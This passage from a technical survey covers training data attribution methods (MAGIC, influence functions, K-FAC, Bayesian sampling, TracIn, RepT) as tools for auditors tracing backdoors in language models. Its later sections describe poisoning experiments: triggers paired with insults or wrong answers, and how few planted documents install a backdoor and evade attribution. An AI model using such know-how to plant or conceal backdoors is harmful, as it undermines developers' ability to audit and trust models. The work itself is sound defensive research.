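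MAGIC is also limited by computation, because every query takes three to five times as much as training the model. For the image classifier, that was 15 minutes on one GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, though they can handle further queries with little extra computation. For a large language model, a query would take the equivalent of three to five more pretraining runs, which is more computation than most auditors have. An auditor who already suspects certain documents could use less computation by retraining once without them, and would see their actual effect. MAGIC is mainly useful when the auditor has found a suspicious behaviour but doesn't know which documents caused it.

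MAGIC requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to data from those steps. So for MAGIC too, the hardest behaviours to attribute are those that emerged abruptly or very early.

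Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure any weighted sum of queries, so they measured a few well-chosen sums and reconstructed the individual scores from them. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their better method for predicting retraining reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the language model, far below MAGIC's. A query unlike all the others would probably lose the most accuracy, since the shared sums contain little information about it. But linearity also allows an auditor who has several prompts that trigger one behaviour to add their gradients together and search for the common cause in a single pass.

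### Errors that accumulate along the training run

Unrolling methods that use less compute also have errors. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods' estimates with the true effect of leaving one example out of one training step. The largest avoidable error arose because existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers train most modern models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Deng and colleagues' formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001. For Llama 3.2-1B, the largest model they tested, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

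Most of the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of how the parameters would change. It grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Estimates for examples from the last few steps were nearly perfect at every learning rate. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust such scores for fine-tuning data than for documents from the start of pretraining. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. The method they extended replaces the Hessian at each step with the empirical Fisher, so unrolling does not always avoid the problems of approximate curvature.

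### Randomness between training runs

Attribution scores can also vary between training runs on the same data. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which sums gradient products over checkpoints) each select quite different sets of influential examples when only the shuffling of the data changes.

Averaging over runs reduces noise but can hide an effect. Suppose models trained without certain documents give a dangerous answer 10 percent of the time, whatever the random seed. When the documents are included, one run in ten produces a model that always gives the answer, and the other nine produce models that never do. The average is 10 percent in both cases, so a method that predicts averages would find no influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how the whole distribution of outputs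 over training runs depends on the data. They identify examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

They also derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling, without assuming that the loss is convex. This justifies the formula for neural networks better than the derivation from a unique minimum does, but the formula still describes only the effect of small changes in the data.

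The decision determines which of these quantities an auditor needs. Someone investigating a model already in use needs to know how the documents affected the training run that produced it, which requires the developer's record of the initial parameters and data order. A developer deciding whether to delete the documents before the next run needs to know how often training on them would produce the behaviour across random seeds, because the next run's seed can't be known in advance.

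## Evidence from Bayesian deep learning

Bayesian deep learning replaces one trained network with a probability distribution over the parameter settings that plausibly explain the training data. A common approximation to this distribution uses the inverse curvature matrix, which influence functions also use. Researchers in the field have therefore encountered many of the same errors along flat directions. But most of their tests measure predictive accuracy, and a method can predict accurately while removing nearly all the influence of a rare group.

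### Influence as a covariance

Suppose that the loss is a negative log-probability and that, before seeing any data, we expect each parameter to be close to zero, with variance $1/\kappa$. The number $\kappa$ is the *precision* of this prior. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior* distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta\|^2\Big).$$

Training with weight decay searches for its peak, $\theta^\star$. The *Laplace approximation*, which David MacKay introduced for neural networks in 1992, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on that peak. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature there:

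$$\Sigma = (N H + \kappa I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(H + \frac{\kappa}{N} I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Now draw many parameter settings from this Gaussian and record two losses for each, one on the query and one on a training example $z_m$. To first order, each loss changes by its gradient times the displacement from $\theta^\star$, so the covariance of the two losses is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f, L(z_m)\big) \approx \nabla f^\top \Sigma\, \nabla L(z_m) = \frac{1}{N}\,\tau_\gamma(z_m), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\kappa}{N}.$$

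The right-hand side is the predicted effect of removing $z_m$, with a damping constant of $\kappa/N$. Removing an example makes parameters with a high loss on it more plausible. If those parameters also have a high loss on the query, the expected query loss rises.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the exact posterior instead of a Gaussian approximation. Under the exact posterior, the derivative of the expected query loss with respect to the weight of $z_m$ is exactly minus the covariance between the query loss and the loss on $z_m$. The influence function is the leading term of this derivative when the posterior is close to Gaussian.

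The 250 documents in a million each have a curvature of 1 along the group's direction, so the total curvature is 250. Without a prior, the variance along that direction is 1/250, or 0.004, and removing one document has an effect of the same size. A prior precision of 1,000, equivalent to damping of 0.001, reduces both to 0.0008. An approximation that misestimates the variance along a direction by some factor therefore misestimates the influence along it by the same factor.

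The covariance also contains terms that the influence function leaves out. One of them is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_f\, \Sigma\, H_m\, \Sigma\big),$$

where $H_f$ and $H_m$ are the Hessians of the two losses. It can be positive even when both gradients are zero. In the previous section, ten examples with a target of 1 and no ridge penalty all had influence scores of zero, because the model fitted them perfectly. If the query is another such example, this term gives each of them an influence of 0.005. The posterior variance of $\theta$ is 1/10 with all ten examples and 1/9 with nine, so removing one raises the expected query loss from 0.050 to 0.056. The covariance therefore detects that perfectly learned examples still hold the parameter in place. It still extrapolates linearly, though. It predicts a rise of only 0.05 for removing all ten, when in fact nothing would constrain $\theta$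 any more and the expected loss would be infinite.

### Why sampled networks fit badly

The obvious way to use a Laplace approximation is to draw parameters from it, run the network with each draw, and average the predictions. When the approximation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, this can make a good classifier much less accurate. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) tested this on a network with 44,000 parameters in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. Average accuracy on held-out images was 14.6 percent on MNIST and 9.8 percent on FashionMNIST, about the same as random guessing. When they drew from the same distribution but used a linearised version of the network, accuracy was 92.6 and 86.2 percent.

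Roy and colleagues trace the failure to directions in which the Gauss-Newton matrix has no curvature. The data contribute nothing to the precision there, so the variance is $1/\kappa$, the same as before training. The Gauss-Newton section had an example of such a direction, in a network with two weights and the output $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$. At $x = w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the curvature along $(1, -1)$ is zero, so the linearised output does not change when the weights become $1 + t$ and $1 - t$. The actual output becomes

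$$(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2.$$

With a prior precision of 1, a sample one standard deviation away has $t = 0.71$ and an output of 0.5. The output stays at 1 only on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and a Gaussian spreads its samples along a straight line that leaves this curve.

A large network has many directions without curvature, and Roy and colleagues provide two kinds of evidence that they matter. When they added training data to a model of fixed size, the rank of the curvature matrix rose, which left fewer of these directions, and the samples fitted better. They also built a sampler that recomputes the matrix as it moves and avoids directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. It reached 98.7 percent accuracy on MNIST and 90.6 percent on FashionMNIST without linearising the network.

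In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) attribute poor predictions more to how the samples are used than to the covariance. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact curvature of a linearised network, so they argue that the predictions should come from that network too. They fitted the function $5\tanh(wx + b)$ to data that step up from 0 to 1. The true posterior contained only positive slopes $w$, but its Gaussian approximation extended to negative ones. In the original model, samples with negative slopes made the predictions fall where the data rose, while the linearised model gave sensible predictions for the same samples.

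This matters for attribution because an influence score is already linear. It uses the gradients at $\theta^\star$ and never runs the network with parameters far from $\theta^\star$. Poor accuracy in sampled networks is therefore weak evidence against influence functions, even when the sampling and the influence function use the same curvature matrix.

### A Kronecker posterior that seemed to work

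One result appeared to favour Kronecker factors. According to Immer and colleagues, the K-FAC posterior that Ritter, Botev and Barber proposed in 2018 did not seem to underfit in this way, although they ran the original network on their samples. It would be odd if a cruder matrix gave a better posterior. Immer and colleagues found the explanation in how Ritter and colleagues had added the prior. Instead of adding a constant to the whole matrix, they added its square root to each factor:

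$$(A + \sqrt{\gamma}\, I) \otimes (S + \sqrt{\gamma}\, I) = A \otimes S + \gamma I + \sqrt{\gamma}\,(A \otimes I + I \otimes S).$$

The last term has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. It raises every eigenvalue of the precision, which narrows the posterior. Immer and colleagues tested K-FAC posteriors for convolutional networks with and without this term. They also measured how well predictive uncertainty separated ordinary test images from images in another dataset, using a detection score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

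| Method | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST detection | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, no sampling | 91.39% | 0.864 | 80.92% | 0.792 |
| K-FAC samples, correct prior | 84.42% | 0.945 | 21.74% | 0.689 |
| K-FAC samples, square root added to each factor | 91.20% | 0.947 | 80.78% | 0.783 |
| K-FAC samples, correct prior, linearised network | 92.25% | 0.955 | 81.37% | 0.843 |

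K-FAC with the correct prior underfits severely on CIFAR-10, so the extra damping, rather than the Kronecker structure, prevented the underfitting. The damped posterior was also about as accurate as the trained network alone and no better at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10. One would expect both results from a posterior so narrow that its samples hardly differ. Roy and colleagues note that a high prior precision reduces underfitting but shrinks the predicted uncertainty almost to zero.

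For an auditor, the extra term can be worse than ordinary damping. Suppose the 250 documents have an input pattern of their own but produce the same output gradient as the rest of the data, for example because a rare trigger leads to a common word. The eigenvalue of $A$ for the rare input is 0.00025 and that of $S$ for the gradient is 1, so K-FAC gives the correct curvature of 0.00025. With ordinary damping of 0.001, the group's score is 800. Adding the square root of the damping, 0.032, to each factor instead gives a curvature of $0.032 \times 1.032$, or about 0.033, and the score falls to 30. If the gradient were as rare as the input, the extra term would hardly matter, because both eigenvalues would be tiny. It is therefore important to know which kind of damping is used in K-FAC code taken from an optimiser.

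### Variance on the training data

In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) consider the stricter requirement that, when the data contain almost no noise, all posterior samples should make the same predictions on the training examples. They prove that even the exact Gauss-Newton Laplace approximation violates it, because with high probability its linearised predictions have positive variance on every training point. They expect diagonal and Kronecker-factored covariances to give still higher variance, because their samples move in directions that change the training predictions. Their main comparisons include diagonal and last-layer covariances but not Kronecker-factored ones, so they do not test this prediction for K-FAC.

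An auditor, however, needs some variance at training points. For a single output with an output curvature of 1, the variance at a training point equals that example's leverage, which is 0.004 for each of the 250 documents. Zero variance there would imply that removing any single document has no effect.

Miani and colleagues' own solution, the *projected posterior*, has this property. It gives the full prior variance to directions with zero curvature and no variance to all others, however flat. They prove that its covariance differs from the exact one by at most $1/(\lambda_{\min} + \kappa)$ along any direction, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the summed curvature. But this bound equals the entire exact variance along the flattest direction with non-zero curvature. If a rare group depends on that direction, the projected posterior loses all of the group's influence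 while still satisfying the bound. The method suits its purpose, which is to flag unfamiliar inputs without degrading predictions on familiar ones.

Leverage cannot exceed 1 with the exact matrix, so an estimate above 1 also reveals an error in the approximation. In the earlier example of a rare input that always occurs with a rare gradient, undamped K-FAC predicted an effect of 16 from removing one document. The document and the query had the same gradient, so the document's estimated leverage was also 16. An auditor can compute the estimated leverage of the top-ranked documents and distrust any value above 1. This check does not catch underestimates. In the example where EK-FAC's eigenvectors hid the group, the estimated leverage was 0.000012 instead of 0.004, which is wrong but still within the possible range.

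Several experiments compared covariances using linearised predictions, which removes the main cause of underfitting and so isolates the quality of the matrix. Immer and colleagues did this on small classification tasks, using networks with two hidden layers. On vehicle recognition, the average negative log-probability of the correct label (lower is better) was 0.428 with the full Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.618 with only its diagonal. On handwritten digits, it was 0.250 with the full matrix and 0.409 with the diagonal. The trained network alone scored 0.420 on vehicles and 0.094 on digits, so even the full matrix made predictions worse on the digits.

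Diagonal covariances can also be too narrow. Miani and colleagues cite Foong and colleagues (2019), who showed that diagonal covariances underestimate uncertainty between clusters of training data, and found a similar failure in their own regression test. Fully correlated posteriors were suitably uncertain in the gap between clusters. In the introduction's example of a diagonal valley, dropping the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian makes the variance along the flat floor about fifty times too small. A rare group that depends on the combination of parameters along that floor would lose influence by the same factor.

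The closest test to a rare group used photographs of faces. Miani and colleagues trained a network with four million parameters on the CelebA dataset after holding out three kinds of face, then checked whether the variance of the predictions would identify them as unfamiliar. The detection scores were:

| Held-out faces | Laplace, low-rank | Laplace, diagonal | Projected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
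| Bald only | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Eyeglasses only | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Moustache only | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The diagonal version performs close to chance, so it mixed the directions that the unfamiliar faces use with directions that the training data constrain. The low-rank version works even though it estimates only a few hundred of the sharpest directions and treats the rest as having no curvature, because detecting a *new* group requires knowing only which directions are sharp. Estimating the influence of a group with a few training examples also requires knowing how flat the flat directions are, and this test would not reveal errors in those curvature estimates.

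### Which failures carry over to influence

Directions with exactly zero curvature cause most of the problems for sampled networks but none for an influence score computed with the exact Gauss-Newton matrix. As Miani and colleagues point out, the loss gradient of a training example is a combination of the gradients of the network's outputs on that example. If the matrix has no curvature along a direction, no training example's loss gradient has a component along it. Even if the inverse multiplies that component by $1/\gamma$, it stays zero. In the two-weight network, the training gradient is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the direction $(1, -1)$ that ruined the samples.

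Cross-entropy needs one more step, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is zero in that direction. The prediction errors sum to zero across the classes, so the loss gradient has no component in that direction either.

The same reasoning applies to inputs that training never covered. Roy and colleagues mention a result by Izmailov and colleagues (2021) that linear dependencies in a dataset leave a hyperplane of parameters unconstrained. In the simplest case, a pixel is black in every training image. Its weights keep their prior variance, so a bright spot there in a test image adds random numbers to the outputs of sampled networks. This is harmless for attribution because no training gradient involves those weights, so no training image receives influence through them.

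An approximate matrix can lose this protection, either because the curvature sample lacks the trigger phrase or because Kronecker factors mix up inputs and gradients. The estimated posterior is then computed as if the model had never learned the backdoor. Kreer and colleagues found a milder form of the sampling problem when they fitted EK-FAC to a million examples chosen to represent the Pile, a large text corpus. The influence scores depended on which data they used for the fit.

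Miani and colleagues developed an algorithm that could help an auditor find documents the curvature sample does not cover. It splits the sample into small batches. For each batch in turn, it removes the part of a vector that lies along that batch's gradients, which requires inverting only a small matrix. Repeating the cycle leaves the part of the vector that is perpendicular to all the gradients in the sample. They ran a version that uses one loss gradient per example, instead of one gradient per output, on an image model trained on ImageNet. Each cycle takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

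Applying the algorithm to a document's gradient would show how much of the gradient lies outside the directions covered by the sample. If most of it does, the document's score comes mainly from damping and contains almost no information about curvature. In a large network, nearly every new document's gradient lies partly outside those directions, so only an unusually large outside portion is informative.

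Roy and colleagues' work also reveals a problem with damping that remains even when the curvature is exact. Multiplying $w_1$ by 3 and dividing $w_2$ by 3 leaves the two-weight network's output unchanged for every input. Suppose that only the 250 documents use this pair of weights, each with an output curvature and a prediction error of 1, and that the query is another such document. Without damping, the group's score is 4,000 in both versions. With damping of 0.001, it is about 1,330 in the original network and 2,780 in the rescaled one, because rescaling changes the lengths of the gradients but the damping stays fixed. The share of a rare group's influence that remains after damping therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent parameter settings the optimiser reached.

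### Sampling losses instead of inverting a matrix

Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance directly. Their *Bayesian influence function* never forms or inverts a curvature matrix. It samples parameters near the trained model with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\, \nabla J_t(\theta_t) + \kappa\,(\theta_t - \theta^\star)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\; \xi_t.$$

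Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla J_t$ is the average gradient on a random batch, $n$ sets how much weight the data get, and $\xi_t$ is noise with variance 1 in each direction. The noise pushes the parameters away from $\theta^\star$. The gradient pulls them back quickly along sharp directions and slowly along flat ones. The term with $\kappa$, called *localisation*, keeps the parameters close to the trained model.

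After each step, the method records the loss on every training example under study and on every query. It repeats this over several independent chains and computes the covariance between the training and query losses. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a correlation, which prevents examples with highly variable losses from dominating. Recording the losses takes only forward passes, and the method works for any differentiable architecture. Keenan and colleagues use the same covariance to look for backdoors. They caution that a Gaussian is not strictly valid for real networks, because their Hessians are singular.

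On a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores and EK-FAC had about the same LDS over five repetitions. The Bayesian method did slightly better when the set of training images under study was small and slightly worse when it was large. Both methods beat TRAK and a plain dot product of gradients. The LDS varied a lot between repetitions. Kreer and colleagues say this could mean that the measure is unreliable or that influence functions do not capture the true effect of single examples.

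Their formula for the LDS also differs from the usual one because it correlates predictions and outcomes across queries within each retrained model, rather than across retrained models for each query. A method could score well partly by predicting which images are hard in general, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier sections.

The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, and retrained it on 100 random halves of them. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the plain dot product and 0.110 for the Bayesian influence function, even after a wide search for good settings. The standard deviations were all above 0.1. Kreer and colleagues attribute the Bayesian method's low score to the sampler. They also let only the attention weights vary in this test, which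 may have left out much of what the model learned.

Noise is a particular problem when searching for rare documents. The Pythia-14M test used 1,200 draws. If they were independent, a correlation estimated from them would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the largest chance correlation among a million unrelated documents would be about 0.14. Successive draws are not independent, so the actual maximum is higher. A planted document whose loss depends mostly on ordinary text could easily have a weaker correlation with the query. Computing the covariance between individual tokens should help, because the rest of the document no longer obscures the token that matters. On Pythia-2.8B, the token-level scores linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals with their spellings. But token-level scoring also multiplies the number of comparisons, and therefore the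 number of chance matches.

The size of the search determines which method takes less computation. For the CIFAR-10 model, EK-FAC was about five times faster. For the largest Pythia models that Kreer and colleagues timed, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster, because EK-FAC first had to fit its factors to a million examples. That comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. With 2,000 draws, the Bayesian method needs 2,000 forward passes to score each document, whereas EK-FAC needs one gradient, which takes about as long as three forward passes. The Bayesian method is therefore better suited to re-examining a few hundred suspect documents than to searching a whole corpus.

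Training several networks from different random starting points might seem a simpler way to get samples, but it produces the wrong covariance. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that, for very wide networks, the Laplace covariance is always larger than an approximation to the covariance across such an ensemble. A single direction with a quadratic loss shows why. If the data contribute a total curvature of $c$, and training penalises distance from a random start with variance $1/\kappa$, the variances are

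$$\text{Laplace: } \frac{1}{c + \kappa}, \qquad \text{ensemble: } \frac{\kappa}{(c + \kappa)^2}.$$

All the networks in an ensemble are trained on the same data, so they agree wherever the data determine the answer, even if the answer depends on very few examples. For the 250 documents and $\kappa = 10$, the ensemble variance is 26 times smaller than the Laplace variance. Using ensemble variance as an influence score would hide the influence of these documents.

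### Localisation as damping

Kreer and colleagues show that, to leading order, localisation does the same thing as damping. If the sampler converges, its covariance near the trained model is approximately $(nH + \kappa I)^{-1}$, so the equivalent damping of the average Hessian is $\kappa / n$. They describe this damping as vanishing, which would be true if $n$ were the size of an ever larger dataset. In their experiments $n$ is a tuned setting, much smaller than the dataset, and the damping is very strong:

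| Experiment | $\kappa$ | $n$ | Equivalent damping | Influence kept at curvature 1 | Influence kept at curvature 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, LDS | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 2% | 0.0005% |
| Pythia-14M, LDS | 50,000 | 800 | 62.5 | 1.6% | 0.0004% |
| Pythia-2.8B, token scores | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 | 22% | 0.007% |
| Pythia models, speed tests | 300 | 30 | 10 | 9% | 0.0025% |

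The last column is for the direction of the 250 documents in a million, which the sampler cannot distinguish at these settings from a direction with no curvature. The higher-order terms do not help, because localisation shrinks the term with the two Hessians in proportion to $1/\kappa^2$, faster than the linear term, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$. Strong localisation therefore turns the Bayesian influence function back into a dot product of gradients along flat directions.

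This hardly affected the LDS on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC scored about the same as the sampler, even though its damping constant of $10^{-8}$ was more than a billion times smaller than the sampler's. When Kreer and colleagues varied $\kappa$ and $n$, the equivalent damping ranged from 0.33 to 1,000, all far above the curvature of any small group, yet the LDS remained stable as long as the sampler converged. An LDS averaged over ordinary test images is evidently a poor guide to how a method treats the directions a rare group depends on.

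One disagreement between the two methods is consistent with this. For a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian scores but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, since oranges help a model recognise fruit but not tell one fruit from another. They think their settings may have been too coarse to capture the distinction between fruits. A backdoor depends on an even finer distinction, between prompts that are identical except for the trigger.

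Weaker localisation would require much longer sampling. When a chain starts from a single point, noise alone gives a flat direction a variance of at most $\eta$ times the number of steps. At the CIFAR-10 step size of 0.00001, this variance reaches 0.001 after 100 steps, which acts like damping of 5 even if $\kappa$ is zero. Lowering the equivalent damping to 0.001 would require $\kappa = 0.2$ and about half a million steps for the variance to approach its final value. A larger step size would reduce the number of steps, but the sharpest directions limit the step size, as they do for an iterative solver. Kreer and colleagues got better results by scaling the steps separately for each parameter, which may speed up movement along flat directions that line up with single parameters.

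## Tests on backdoors and other rare behaviours

Researchers usually grade attribution methods by the LDS, which compares a method's predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. This comparison reveals very little about a rare group, because nearly every random subset keeps about the same share of the group. A random half of a corpus with 250 planted documents keeps 125 of them, give or take 8. If 125 are enough to install a backdoor, every retrained model has it, and the output on a triggered prompt hardly varies. Only about one random half in 1,600 keeps fewer than 100 of the documents. With 400 retrained models, the number Quirke and colleagues used for GPT-2, there is about a one in five chance that any of them was trained on so few.

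When the output does vary, ordinary documents can still dominate the LDS. Suppose that removing any one of the 250 planted documents changes the output by 0.004, while removing any one of a million ordinary documents changes it by 0.0001, up or down. Across random halves of the training data, the output would then vary with a standard deviation of about 0.03 due to the planted documents and 0.05 due to the ordinary ones. A method that scored every ordinary document correctly and every planted one as zero would still predict the outputs with a correlation of about 0.85, far above the LDS of 0.257 that Quirke and colleagues measured for EK-FAC. Yet it would be useless to an auditor trying to find the planted documents.

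Tests that plant known examples are more informative. In a *retrieval test*, researchers check whether a method ranks the planted examples near the top. This needs no retraining, but a method can pass by recognising the examples without measuring their effect. In a *removal test*, researchers delete the top-ranked examples, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

The share of planted examples matters in both. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in pretraining experiments that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues note in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) that the number needed stays nearly constant as datasets grow, so the share shrinks. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents make up 0.00016 percent of a corpus of 160 billion tokens, the size that Chang and colleagues searched with TrackStar. The retrieval tests on language-model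 backdoors described below use shares of 5 to 50 percent.

### Poisoned instructions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 instructions. They added a trigger to 250 of the prompts (5 percent) and an insult to the matching responses. The fine-tuned models produced the insult on more than 99 percent of new prompts with the trigger. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 250 harmful requests, paired with compliant answers, into 4,750 ordinary instructions. They trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additional matrices.

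They then ranked the training examples with several methods. DataInf is a fast approximation to influence functions for models trained with LoRA. LESS rescales gradients with statistics from the Adam optimiser and compares only their directions. The table gives the range of average precision over the three models, where chance is about 0.05:

| Method | Inverse curvature | Backdoor | Harmful requests |
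|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | 0.042–0.060 | 0.086–0.222 |
| DataInf | Yes | 0.038–0.070 | 0.020–0.140 |
| TracIn | No | 0.049–0.066 | 0.117–0.261 |
| TracIn with normalised gradients | No | 0.047–0.080 | 0.332–0.592 |
| LESS | No | 0.048–0.113 | 0.591–0.728 |
| RepT | No | 1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |

A poor curvature approximation cannot be the main reason influence functions failed on the backdoor, since TracIn uses no curvature matrix and also scored near chance. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. Apart from the trigger and the insult, a poisoned example was an ordinary instruction with an ordinary response. The gradient averages over all the response tokens, so the few insult tokens contribute little.

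Gradient size explains more of the results on harmful requests than on the backdoor. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product favours them whatever they contain. Normalising the gradients multiplied TracIn's average precision on harmful requests by 2 to 3.5, but hardly helped on the backdoor. The table has no row for influence functions with normalised gradients, so the gap between influence functions and LESS does not show that the inverse curvature made the results worse.

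Gradient methods did much better when the wrong content made up more of the response. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 short answers with a false fact, such as one that replaced silver with sodium. Influence functions reached an average precision of 0.41 to 0.66 and TracIn reached 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.10 for chance. TracIn scored higher in all six comparisons, although sometimes only slightly.

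Li and colleagues' method, RepT, compares internal activations instead of parameter gradients. For each example, it takes the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. It joins the two into one vector and ranks training examples by their vectors' cosine similarity to the query's vector. For a seven-billion-parameter model, this took 0.37 hours, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

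A text search for the trigger would have matched RepT's perfect score of 1 on the backdoor, because every poisoned prompt contained the trigger and no clean prompt did. The activations at the end of the prompt probably encode whether the trigger is present. Li and colleagues did not retrain without the examples that RepT ranked highest, so they did not test whether RepT measures influence or only resemblance.

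Their results also give a reason to be careful about generalising from LoRA to pretraining, which changes all the parameters and uses far more data. When they trained all the parameters of the seven-billion-parameter model on the data with harmful requests, only 28 percent of the top 100 examples under LESS were harmful, and influence functions ran out of memory. With LoRA, 85 percent were harmful, though the paper also reports 43 percent for what appears to be the same setting.

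### A trigger that is sometimes harmless

The conditional backdoor in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* is a harder test because the wrong answers depend on the context as well as the trigger. The training set had 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger appeared in an activating context and the answer was wrong. In another 500, the same kind of trigger appeared in a different context and the answer was right. The remaining 4,000 had no trigger. After fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen3-8B gave the wrong answer to 80.9 percent of new questions with both the trigger and the activating context, and answered about 94 percent of the others correctly.

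The experiment compared four attribution methods and several choices of $f$, the quantity whose change they estimate. One choice was the loss on the whole response, which included an explanation before the answer. Another was the *answer logit*, the model's raw score for the wrong answer. The average precision for finding the 500 harmful examples was as follows, where chance is 0.105:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, response loss | Qwen3-8B, answer logit | Gemma-2-9B, answer logit | Llama-3.1-8B, answer logit |
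|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0.448 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.450 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.414 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.464 |

The most direct comparison of curvature treatments here is between TRAK, which corrects for curvature, and the dot product, which does not. TRAK was never clearly better, but it also compresses the gradients, which could cancel a benefit from the correction. Changing $f$ from the response loss to the answer logit roughly doubled the average precision of both methods on Qwen3-8B, and using gradients from several checkpoints made a much larger difference.

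Saturation would explain the advantage of using checkpoints. Planted answers produce almost no gradient once the model has learned them, but they still produce large gradients at earlier checkpoints. Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation. It learned the backdoor least well of the three models, with a success rate of 49 percent. The methods that use only the final model did better on it than on the other two, and TracIn had almost no advantage. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three models.

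A method that compares only activations had an average precision of 0.492 on Qwen3-8B, but its results varied widely between training runs. Of the 500 examples it ranked highest, 21 percent had the trigger in a harmless context, about twice the share of such examples in the training set. So it partly matched the trigger rather than the behaviour. RepT adds a gradient to the activations, which may reduce this problem, but Li and colleagues' data had no harmless triggers with which to test this.

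The query also has to reproduce the behaviour. When the question lacked the trigger, or when $f$ measured the correct answer instead of the wrong one, none of the four gradient methods in the table had an average precision above 0.31. An auditor who had never seen the backdoor triggered could not have run the successful search.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

The same paper reports a removal test. For each method, it deleted the 500 top-ranked examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B again with the same random seed and settings. Results are averages over three seeds:

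| Examples removed | Share of harmful examples found | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 harmful examples | 100% | 5.0% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| TRAK, answer logit | 20% | 81.1% |
| LESS, response loss | 11% | 62.0% |
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |

When $f$ was the answer margin (the answer's score minus that of its strongest competitor), TracIn left about 126 harmful examples in the data, but they no longer installed the backdoor. The 500 harmless examples with a trigger may have made the backdoor harder to learn. A removal test like this therefore measures whether a method finds enough of the planted examples to break the behaviour, and cannot distinguish a method that finds 75 percent of them from one that finds them all.

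This threshold also limits what a first-order estimate can predict. Removing one of the 500 examples probably barely changes the success rate, but removing 374 eliminates the backdoor. Adding up 374 tiny effects would not have predicted that, even with exact curvature.

The row for LESS shows why the test needs several runs. LESS found no more harmful examples than random selection did, but the average success rate still fell to 62 percent. The standard deviation over the three seeds was 29 points, so probably one run failed to learn the backdoor for an unrelated reason. An auditor who did only that run might have concluded that the deleted examples had caused the backdoor.

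### Searching for a concept instead of a response

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed $f$ more radically. A model's activations at a given layer form a vector $a(x)$ for each input $x$, and some directions in this space correspond to traits such as malice. If $v$ is such a direction, Concept Influence uses $f = v^\top a(x)$ and leaves the rest of the influence formula as it was:

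$$\tau(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The search then looks for data that strengthen the trait, rather than data that make the exact wording of one response more likely.

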